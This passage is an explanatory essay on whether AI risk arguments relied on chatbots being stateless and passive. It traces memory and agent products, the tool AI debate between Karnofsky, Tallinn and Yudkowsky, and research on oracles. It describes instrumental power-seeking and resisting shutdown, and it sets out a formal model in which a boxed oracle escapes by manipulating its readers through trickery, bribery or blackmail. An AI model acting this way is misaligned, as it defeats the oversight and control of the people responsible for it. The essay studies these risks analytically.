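# Did AI risk arguments ever depend on AI systems being stateless and passive?

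## What statelessness and passivity are, and how to test whether an argument needs them

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern systems that pursue goals over long periods and act on the world. The chatbots through which most people first met AI did neither. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could not use anything from one conversation in the next, and it produced text only after somebody typed something. A system is *stateless* if it carries nothing from one session to the next except what a person or program puts back into the input. It is *passive* if it produces output only when asked and leaves any action in the world to a person.

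Leading AI products have since lost most of their statelessness and passivity. People disagree about whether any argument about AI risk failed as a result. The dispute is hard to settle for all the arguments at once, because these limits were in different parts of the system and people relied on them for different purposes.

### Four kinds of system

The two properties are independent of each other, and real products fill all four combinations.

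| | Leaves action to a person | Acts through tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts each session blank** | Plain chatbot | One-off coding agent |
| **Carries notes between sessions** | Chatbot with memory | Standing agent with memory |

A user asks a plain chatbot for a letter of complaint, pastes it into an email and sends it. A week later, the chatbot has no record of the dispute. Adding memory changes only what the chatbot retains between conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later asks for help with a birthday card. ChatGPT remembers and suggests a jellyfish in a party hat, but the parent still has to print the card.

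An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. A one-off agent given a bug to fix, for example, reads files, edits them, runs tests and stops. It doesn't need to keep anything afterwards. *Talaria* (2026), an engineering paper on running very large models, defines a session as one user task from start to finish. The median session in its data took 11 calls to the model and the longest took 187. The median pause between calls while a tool ran was 0.39 seconds, too short for a person to approve each step.

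OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's email, files and chat apps, belongs in the last cell of the table. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), its memory is a set of files that hold the agent's persona, rules and skills, along with what it has learned. The program loads these files into the model's input at the start of every session, and the agent rewrites them as it works.

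OpenClaw also shows that passivity has two parts, not acting and not starting without a task from a person. The coding agent acts, but only after a person has given it a task, while OpenClaw can start without one. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, a scheduler sends the model a prompt every 30 minutes by default, even if nobody has typed anything. The standard prompt only instructs the model to follow the checklist if there is one, not to revive old tasks, and to stay silent if nothing needs attention. An owner who wants the agent to go through the inbox every morning has to set that up.

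### Where a limit can sit

A language model is a trained network of numerical weights that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) points out that "stateless" means only that these weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Lin distinguishes three places where a system can hold information. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data. The *context window* is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. External stores, such as logs and user profiles, hold the rest, and the product copies selected pieces from them into the context window.

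The companies tell developers about the network's blankness quite openly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main programming interface as stateless, so that a developer sends the whole conversation again with each new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* has the same warning for OpenAI's models. Commercial chatbots do the resending out of the user's sight, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Even in the middle of a conversation, then, the network starts from nothing at every reply, and the product supplies the thread. (Anthropic now has a test feature that stores the conversation on its own side for a few minutes. That moves the storage from the customer to Anthropic and leaves the network as it was.)

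ChatGPT's memory extends the same method across conversations. The programmer Simon Willison looked at the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives at the start of each chat. His blog note *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, reports that they describe a tool named "bio". When the model sends a message to this tool, the product saves it and includes it in the instructions for later chats, without changing the model's weights. Conversations can still affect the weights of later models, since OpenAI may train them on what users type, including saved memories, unless the users opt out.

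Passivity works in much the same way. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT use outside services, it wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that language models by themselves can only "emit text", and that another process must follow any instructions in the text. This is still true. An *agent framework* is software that serves as this other process. It runs a model in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs become actions and the results become new inputs. Even OpenClaw's network only answers when prompted, though the prompts come from a timer.

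So a critic who calls a language model a stateless text predictor can be right about the network and wrong about the system around it. Three layers need keeping apart:

- The *network* is stateless and passive in nearly every current system, including those that remember and act.
- The *product* is what a developer builds around the network: the stored history, the memory tool, the connections to email or a code editor.
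- The *deployment* is how a particular user or firm has set the product up. A ChatGPT user can switch memory off. An OpenClaw owner can set the heartbeat interval to zero, which stops the recurring prompts.

Most of the limits on early chatbots were *product limits*, restrictions that come from how a model is packaged and sold. A developer can lift them without training a new kind of model. A safety argument that relies on a product limit therefore holds only until a new release removes the limit, and one that relies on a deployment setting holds only until someone changes the setting.

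Forgetting always had safety drawbacks as well as benefits. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots for guidance, uses the example of a model that gives harmful advice in one session and in the next has no record of it and no commitment to putting it right.

### How the limits went

OpenAI announced plugins on March 23, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and at first gave them to a small group of users. The company was somewhat cautious in making ChatGPT less passive. Its browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms. Its code interpreter ran programs without internet access, in a workspace that lasted for one chat. Plugins from outside firms such as Expedia and Instacart could act for users at their explicit request.

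A week later, on March 30, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's models to break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with tools such as web browsing and file management. He could do this without OpenAI lifting any restriction, because once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can build a loop that keeps prompting it. Passivity is therefore a weaker limit than a list of ChatGPT's features would suggest.

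OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in stages, according to dated updates to its announcement. It began testing the feature with a small share of users on February 13, 2024, and by September 5 memory was available to free and paying users. On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a paying user's past conversations, in addition to the notes it had saved. Free users got a lighter version from June 3, 2025. Users could read and delete the early notes, but insights that a product gathers from a whole chat history are harder to inspect.

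Over the same period, developers moved from plugins, each of which gave a model access to one service, to agents that use a computer as a person does. OpenAI now documents its coding agent, Codex, and a tool that lets a model click, type, scroll and inspect screenshots. GPT-5.4, which the company released on March 5, 2026, had computer use built in.

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. When it took its present name at the end of January 2026, it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. It was not the first system of its kind, but according to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*, earlier agent frameworks were for people who wrote code, and OpenClaw made such systems available to people who didn't.

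### The classic argument, step by step

A system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The argument for worrying about misalignment is older than any of these products. It can be outlined in five steps, and memory and action enter the argument at different steps.

1. **Capability.** Developers build AI systems that outperform people in most fields that matter. *Assumes neither memory nor action. A system could out-think people and only ever answer questions.*
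2. **Goals.** Some of these systems pursue goals, which is to say that they select actions for the results those actions will bring. *Assumes action, and something that keeps the goal in place over time.*
3. **Mismatch.** Training does not reliably produce the goals that the developers had in mind. *Assumes neither.*
4. **Instrumental reasons.** Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to gain power and to resist correction. *Assumes a future in which the system can use what it gains, and so either memory or very long sessions.*
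5. **Loss of control.** Some systems act on these reasons with success, and people cannot take control back. *Assumes action, whether directly or through people whom the system has persuaded.*

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the core of the AI risk argument: systems may come to exceed human reasoning in nearly all fields, and most goals, even benign ones, are easier to achieve with more resources.

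A model's weights can provide the memory that the goals step calls for. Every session starts from the same weights, so a goal that training put there would be present each time without any notes. A stateless system still lacks a record of its progress in earlier sessions. The limits also have some bearing on the mismatch step. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) cites a proposal that training is more likely to leave an agent with undesirable goals if the agent operates over long time horizons and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Memory would help an agent do both.

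All of these are assumptions about systems that developers were going to build. ChatGPT in 2022 did not satisfy them, and the argument did not require it to. When agents with memory arrived, one of the assumptions came true. Their arrival weakened any argument for low risk that starts from the chatbot's limits, because the new agents did not share all of those limits.

### The removal test

To test each case in the following sections, we delete the premise that the system is stateless or passive, keep the rest, and see what happens to the conclusion. If the conclusion fails or clearly weakens, we call the premise *load-bearing*.

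A bank might call its chatbot harmless because it can only produce text and cannot move money. That argument no longer holds once the bank connects the chatbot to its payment system. The bank might also say that the chatbot cannot help anyone make a nerve agent because it is bad at chemistry. This is an *inability argument*, which claims that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm. On the face of it, adding memory or tools should not affect this argument.

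Adding memory or tools often changes an argument's other premises, which makes it hard to "keep the rest" as the test requires. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The tools supplied much of the skill. Memory may have a similar effect. DeChant expects agents that can recall past episodes to be better at planning and solving problems, and also better placed to deceive. A fair use of the test has to account for these side effects instead of holding every other premise fixed.

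The test also comes out differently depending on what the limit was doing in the first place. It can play four roles.

**A premise for low risk.** The bank's claim about moving money is of this kind. It stands or falls with the limit.

A limit such as passivity can act as a discount inside a risk estimate. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks it 60% likely that anyone will build capable agents, and 10% likely that catastrophe follows if they do. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Once the agents exist, the first factor becomes 1 and the estimate rises to 10%. The limit therefore affected the estimate, but removing a discount of 0.6 can raise it by at most two thirds.

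The assumption that AI systems will be stateless or passive can guide research. Someone who expects AI to remain a question-answering tool will fund different work from someone who expects agents. A choice of projects isn't true or false, so the test is whether the same projects would have seemed worth doing without the assumption.

The claim that an AI system "only answers questions" may reassure the public even if it appears in no technical document. Removing it would not change the experts' reasoning, but everyone else would lose that reassurance.

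### Two views of what was lost

On one view, only the public reassurance rested on product limits, not the serious arguments. The classic argument is about agents from its second step on. The companies knew the limits were temporary because they were lifting them. On the day OpenAI announced plugins, it warned of "mistaken or misaligned actions" by models in new domains, and its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email. People who hold this view can also point out that an early proposal for avoiding agents met immediate objections. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed staying safe by building only *tool AI*, which works out and displays options but does not carry them out. According to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would be about as hard to specify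 and make safe.

The other view is that framings shape how people think about risk well before anybody writes a formal safety case. If the people who set priorities pictured AI as a tool, or as an *oracle* restricted to answering questions, that picture helped determine which problems got attention and how high the risk estimates were. Specialists still grade risk partly by these limits. Su and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy and rate the lowest, scripted bots that keep no internal state, as a low security risk because they can do so little. This rating is a judgement about existing software, not a forecast, but it shows how readily people associate stateless tools with low risk.

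The two views conflict less than their holders tend to think, since the first is mainly about premises and the second about discounts and research agendas. A published safety case that fails the removal test would count against the first. Supporting the second would take evidence that someone would have set a different budget or probability if they had not pictured AI as a passive machine.

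## Karnofsky's tool AI objection and the funding decision it affected

Holden Karnofsky's writings offer one of the few ways to check whether the view of AI as a tool ever affected funding. He argued that advanced AI would probably be a tool, and he helped decide whether donors should support the Singularity Institute, the main organization that expected it to be an agent. He later explained publicly why he had changed his mind. The institute, a small charity where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

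The Institute's case was a version of the classic argument, applied to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. As Karnofsky understood it, the AGI's goal would be a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes, and it would try to get the highest score. Researchers therefore needed a theory of how to write a safe, or "Friendly", utility function before anyone built an AGI.

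### A program that reports instead of acting

Karnofsky took his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) talked by phone on May 10 and then exchanged emails until late June. If a computer could calculate what would follow from different actions, Karnofsky asked, why couldn't its designers have it print the answer and stop there? He had Google Maps in mind. It compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver is free to change the settings or ignore the advice. He sketched a short program for a "Google Maps AGI":

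1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take each possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and keep the action that scores highest.
4. Report that action, with its expected consequences.

Only the prediction step, he thought, would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set the tool's procedure beside an agent's:

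| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given data D | The same calculation |
| **Second step** | Summarize the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to, which other actions score well | Carry out A |

Both procedures look for the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *f* predicts what *a* would lead to and *U* scores the result. They differ only in what happens to *a* afterwards. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so anyone able to write a utility function for an agent could write a display instead. He also saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive, since neither of its steps is an instruction to make P large. He thought this distinguished the tool from an oracle, which he took to be either an agent locked in a box or an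 agent whose goal is to answer helpfully.

Karnofsky concluded that a tool ought to be the "default picture" of AGI because practically all software so far could run as a tool and usually did, and software kept surpassing people in new fields. He added, less confidently, that intelligence seemed to consist of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

Karnofsky still considered AI dangerous. He had told Tallinn that a Google Maps AGI would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He also put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody launched an all-powerful agent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was Friendly. He objected that the Institute was preparing for the more dangerous design, and encouraging others to build it, when the ordinary way of writing software led to a safer one.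 He thought a tool could even help researchers work out what Friendliness required and test their ideas by experiment.

### Tallinn's loop

Tallinn replied that anyone who had the tool could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code. A "master program" could repeatedly query the predictor for the best next step and carry out each answer. In his example, the goal is to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and each answer specifies which packets of data to send across the internet. When he asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky also accepted that rival groups would feel strategic pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. He thought this hardly mattered, though, because the first reckless owner of such a tool would probably win with it anyway.

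Karnofsky did not expect careful people to add the loop until they were very confident it was safe. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". In 2012 he added that a programmer greedy enough to launch an agent for the sake of power wouldn't bother with Friendliness theory either, so the remedy for that danger was security, not more theory. This answer assumes that only reckless people would build agents, but large companies later released them as ordinary products while employing people to work on their safety.

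The two steps are as easy to rejoin as to separate, since a programmer can change "display" back to "carry out". By Karnofsky's own account, then, the tool's safety came from a product limit. Auto-GPT's loop was a crude version of Tallinn's master program.

By the end of the emails, the two men disagreed mostly about what people would choose to do. Tallinn broke Karnofsky's position into three conditions: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Based only on the number of conditions, Tallinn put the chance that all three would hold below 10%. After weighing other evidence, he put it probably below 1%. He took Karnofsky to be 99% sure that all three would hold. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but captured his main intuitions.

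### What "report" would have to mean

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, challenged the account of the tool's internal workings, which Tallinn had mostly left unchallenged. He pointed out that a real planner cannot examine every possible action. It has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's goal.

The reporting step also worried Yudkowsky. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. If the designers then required plans that people can understand, the program would have to model its reader and choose an explanation by its expected effect, which brings back the kind of optimization the tool was meant to avoid. He borrowed an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program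 predicts certain, imminent death. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Programmers would compute AIXI's best plan, print it with a fixed routine that has no goals, question it, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then have the plan carried out by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI represents the world as a huge mixture of programs that predict sensor readings. The contents of these programs need not correspond to objects a person would recognize, so a printing routine would have nothing readable to print. Even listing a plan's "effects" requires some knowledge of what people care about. A plan to free up storage space might overwrite everyone's music, and a program that had no information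 about the value people place on music might leave that out.

Karnofsky granted that these were real difficulties but said that developers had often solved similar ones by building good interfaces. He gave the example of Google Maps, whose raw calculations few people could follow but whose route map explains them well enough. Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy because the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting Netflix users' ratings blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point, and Karnofsky later mostly came to agree with him.

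Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious path. The AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not settled on them as the answer to AI risk. He added that most software acts without a user's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. People notice the programs that ask for approval and overlook the rest. This weakens Karnofsky's appeal to past software but doesn't refute him, because he was mainly claiming that software *can* run as a tool. Still, a stability control that waited for the driver's approval would be useless, so the examples raise the question of what is lost by keeping a person in charge of the second step.

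### Why tools would turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that agents would be both more economically competitive and more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument starts from the limit that human review puts on a system's speed. If a person's review takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, faster software can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the time, the largest possible speed-up is 1/*h*. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing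 team's human had made a mistake.

The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. For example, suppose the right answer switches from "no" to "yes" at an unknown point between 0 and 1. A learner given random examples needs something like 1,000 of them to locate the switch to within 0.001, while one that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval needs about 10. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form, along with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also argues that an agent at worst does as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act, and calls this proof trivial.

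As a forecast, Gwern's economic argument is much stronger than the argument about intelligence. It doesn't require agents to be better at everything, and Gwern accepts that law or fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption. Joseph Carlsmith later made incentives of this kind an explicit premise in an estimate of AI risk. The argument about intelligence uses the word "action" very broadly. Many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a network, such as how much weight to give each part of the input. A chatbot can make those choices and still leave all action in the world to its user, so a developer could get many of the gains while keeping Karnofsky's limit. The trivial proof is about what agents are able to do, and it gives a buyer who fears an accident no reason to choose one.

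### What changed Karnofsky's mind

On September 6, 2016, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that when he first encountered the arguments about AI risk in 2007, he was struck most by how few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had strong reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to reply to the arguments. He thought the tool-agent distinction was "a strong candidate" for such a reason.

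He gave a fuller chronology in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Until about mid-2011, he hadn't thought the distinction important enough to press. He then raised it with a number of the Institute's supporters, and he felt that none of them could explain well why anyone should expect agents rather than tools. Friends in technical jobs outside that group often found the tool idea intuitive.

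The tool-agent distinction had become both an argument about AI and a guess about what experts privately believed. Karnofsky gave up the guess first. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for taking the risk seriously. It drew a lot of favorable attention, though Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky also never saw an AI researcher use the tool-agent distinction to criticize the book, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all. Reports from an AI safety conference in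 Puerto Rico, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, convinced him that experts were not holding back the counterarguments he had suspected.

Karnofsky also had technical reasons. He now thought that *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to rule out the transparency he had counted on. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he didn't conclude that it was hopeless.

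Karnofsky stopped expecting tools to be the default more than six years before ChatGPT, when no company had yet removed a limit from a product. He changed his mind because of how researchers were training systems and how experts had reacted to a book.

### What the objection did to the money

Karnofsky doubted the Institute before he raised the tool objection. In a June 2010 blog post, he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous but did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). The tool-agent distinction was one of three objections he gave to the Institute's reasoning when GiveWell declined to recommend it in 2012. The others were that nobody could trust a Friendly design without experiments, and that the future would probably make the whole theory irrelevant.

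He also listed faults in the organization. It had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested its own abilities. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, on a budget of $541,080. Karnofsky wrote that he would be extremely wary of backing such an organization even if he fully accepted its mission. The Institute would therefore almost certainly have gone without a recommendation even if the 2012 critique had left out the tool objection.

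The objection probably did matter somewhat for AI risk as a cause. GiveWell had announced in September 2011 that it would start looking at unconventional causes, through a project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The team began a brief investigation of AI in January 2014 and paused it to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of research grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes that round as the first wave of a $10 million program that Elon Musk had paid for.

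By 2015, the objection had become a caveat. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists it among the uncertainties, saying that people would seem to lose control of an AI only if it functions as an agent, and that useful AIs that aren't agents might well come first. The report still favors preparing for the risk because the stakes are so large.

The objection can therefore account for only part of the time between late 2011 and 2015, and it is hard to say how much. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that going from skeptic to advocate had been a "major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. But he was describing three changes of mind together, and the other two concerned the effective altruism movement, which promoted the cause, and the value of speculative projects that give little feedback along the way. Even on AI, his deeper reason for holding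 back was that the experts were silent. If he had never thought of the tool-agent distinction, he might have gone on assuming that they had some other good argument. The distinction probably made waiting easier to justify and may have prolonged it, but nothing he published shows that it alone decided the matter.

The first grant to MIRI had little to do with the tool AI objection. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the $500,000 award to August 2016. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant it had received, on the day Karnofsky published his change of mind. Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it, mainly because of doubts about MIRI's mathematical research. Its advisers thought this work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the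 output under review to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years in 2017, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019.

### Applying the removal test to both arguments

The Institute's argument for risk assumed that AI systems would be active rather than passive, and Karnofsky objected that it gave almost no argument for this. One paper that the Institute's supporters often recommended to him included goals and action in its definition of AI. The spread of agents makes the assumption look better, but only in part. The Institute expected a machine that would both act on the world and maximize a utility function. An OpenClaw agent acts on the world, but nobody wrote it a utility function, and it isn't obvious that it maximizes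 anything.

Karnofsky's objection depended on the premise that AI will by default display its plans and not carry them out. Without that premise, he could no longer say that the Institute was preparing for the wrong kind of machine. His objection did not depend on AI being stateless, since Google Maps would be just as much a tool if it remembered every trip.

Without the tool premise, Karnofsky's case for lower concern is weaker, and what remains includes his own estimate of a better than 90% chance of disaster from an all-powerful agent. That estimate does not carry over to present agents, which are far from all-powerful, and it assumed a launch without any experiments. He wanted people to give a system more autonomy gradually, as each step proved successful, and OpenAI's cautious introduction of plugins looked something like that. His doubts about proving a design safe in advance also remain,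 since they never depended on the tool premise.

### Scoring the prediction

In April 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced plugins, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* invited LessWrong readers to judge the dispute. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were rushing to turn the new models into agents. Another verdict was that both sides had been fairly wrong, because the tool camp hadn't expected single systems to be useful for so many things and the agent camp hadn't expected so much general ability to come with so little agency.

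The last part of that verdict is out of date. It described a stage that was already ending, and agents that write code or run an inbox are now ordinary products. Karnofsky deserves credit for the order of events, since general-purpose systems that only answered did arrive before capable agents, but he was wrong about how long people would be content with them. Reasonable people found letting the models act very tempting. The early chatbots also weren't quite the tools he had described, because they left action to the user but gave no list of scored options to inspect.

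Gwern's economic forecast has held up well. The argument about learning has a more mixed record, because GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got its broad abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing its data or running experiments. Gwern later added a note saying that the worry about a tool containing dangerous planning of its own had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents. If predicting human text is enough to teach a system to behave like an agent, then leaving out the "carry out" step removes less of the risk than Karnofsky supposed.

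MIRI's side also faced criticism. MIRI's Nate Soares had used the story of a machine told to fill a cauldron to show how hard it is to give an AI even a simple goal. A commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that ChatGPT usually understands what people mean by a request, and expected a robot running a similar model to fill the cauldron without flooding the room. The commenter still considered power-seeking and deception valid concerns, neither of which requires a machine to misunderstand its instructions.

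## Research on question-answering oracles

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle because he took an oracle to be an agent under restraint. Researchers who studied oracles mostly accepted that description. Unlike Karnofsky in 2012, they didn't expect AI to stay passive by default. They asked how designers could restrict a possibly hostile system to answering questions, and whether its answers would then be safe to read.

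### The early case for oracles

In a December 2005 mailing-list thread titled "Passive AI", Bostrom (2005) suggested that it might be easier to give a machine the goal of answering questions than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. His sample instruction was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources, and to output it as a ten-page printout. If designers could rule out crude failures, such as a machine that turns the universe into computing hardware, people could ask it for cancer drugs or advice on building more ambitious AI.

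Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying, also thought an oracle would be easier to build than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, but still called it "tremendously dangerous". He argued that anyone who asks it for a plan lets it reshape the world through them. Bostrom agreed that the people asking questions would have great power, but replied that every design raises the problem of who controls the first AGI. Yudkowsky disputed that an oracle could do without goals, arguing in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a machine with the goal of answering questions also acquires subgoals, such as gathering information and improving its own code.

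In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable problems with controlling even an AI that can only answer questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still cites them to argue that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares oracles with *genies*, which carry out a command and wait for the next, with *sovereigns*, which pursue long-range objectives by themselves, and with tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from its users', and that people could misuse even one that worked perfectly. He also thought that each kind of system could more or less imitate the others, and that it was less obvious than it looked which kinds were safer. According to one reader's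 notes on the chapter, he worried that a powerful tool would need internal search and planning, which might produce agent-like behavior that nobody had prepared for. Designers might therefore do better to build a safe agent from the start.

### A perfect box with a dangerous answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a small formal model of how an oracle could escape through its answers. It assumes a box without leaks, so the oracle can affect the world only by answering. The oracle chooses one output from a set {*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}. Most outputs end the episode, but *e* is an answer that would eventually lead people to release the oracle, perhaps through trickery, bribery or blackmail. Release brings the highest reward available, so an oracle that maximizes reward picks *e*.

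They chose this worst case because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. They offer little evidence that an answer like *e* exists. They mention informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle often talked a supervisor into releasing it, but such games are weak evidence about machines.

An oracle can also do harm without planning to escape. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which makes the forecast badly wrong. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, at which these patients get no extra care and nine in ten die. Hudson notes that ordinary training would make the forecasts swing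 back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that had somehow learned to give the best-scoring answer would forecast 70%.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. The procedure has four steps:

1. People ask about a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
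2. A random device hides the answer with a small probability *p*. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever sees *o*. An automated system waits for the true value of *F* and pays the oracle a score *S*(*F*, *o*).
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a constant reward *c*, whatever it answered, and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

In the original design *c* is zero. The expected reward is

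*p* × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased] + (1 − *p*) × *c*

The second term is the same for every answer, so only the first can affect the oracle's choice. After an erasure, *o* has no influence on *F*, because nobody has read it. Suppose the score is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Its expected value is −Var(*F*) − (E[*F*] − *o*)², with the variance and average taken over erased cases. This is highest when *o* equals the average value *F* would have if nobody saw the forecast. The oracle no longer has a reason to give the answer *e*, because its reward is already fixed by the time anyone reads the answer.

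Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network and 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number *i* earns a profit of 26 − *i*. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the figure in the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, two forecasts are worth comparing:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
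|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 |

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would answer 10.5, the only forecast that would still be correct after publication. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the published ones, where its forecasts changed the profits. The network learned only from erased episodes and had no means of manipulating anyone. The experiment therefore illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test whether a capable system would manipulate its readers if it could.

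A forecast of what would happen if no one saw it can be more useful than an accurate one. In Hudson's hospital example, a counterfactual oracle would answer 90%, and the patient would get the extra care. Holtman (2021) makes a similar point in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, saying that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent what was predicted.

The erasures have to be real, so the hospital would occasionally have to treat a patient without seeing the forecast and record whether the patient died. If people ask whether a new drug works, somebody has to test the drug even when the answer is erased, because otherwise the answer can't be scored. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Holtman proposes a variant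 in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the oracle be unable to manipulate the automated scoring system, which is hard to guarantee if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

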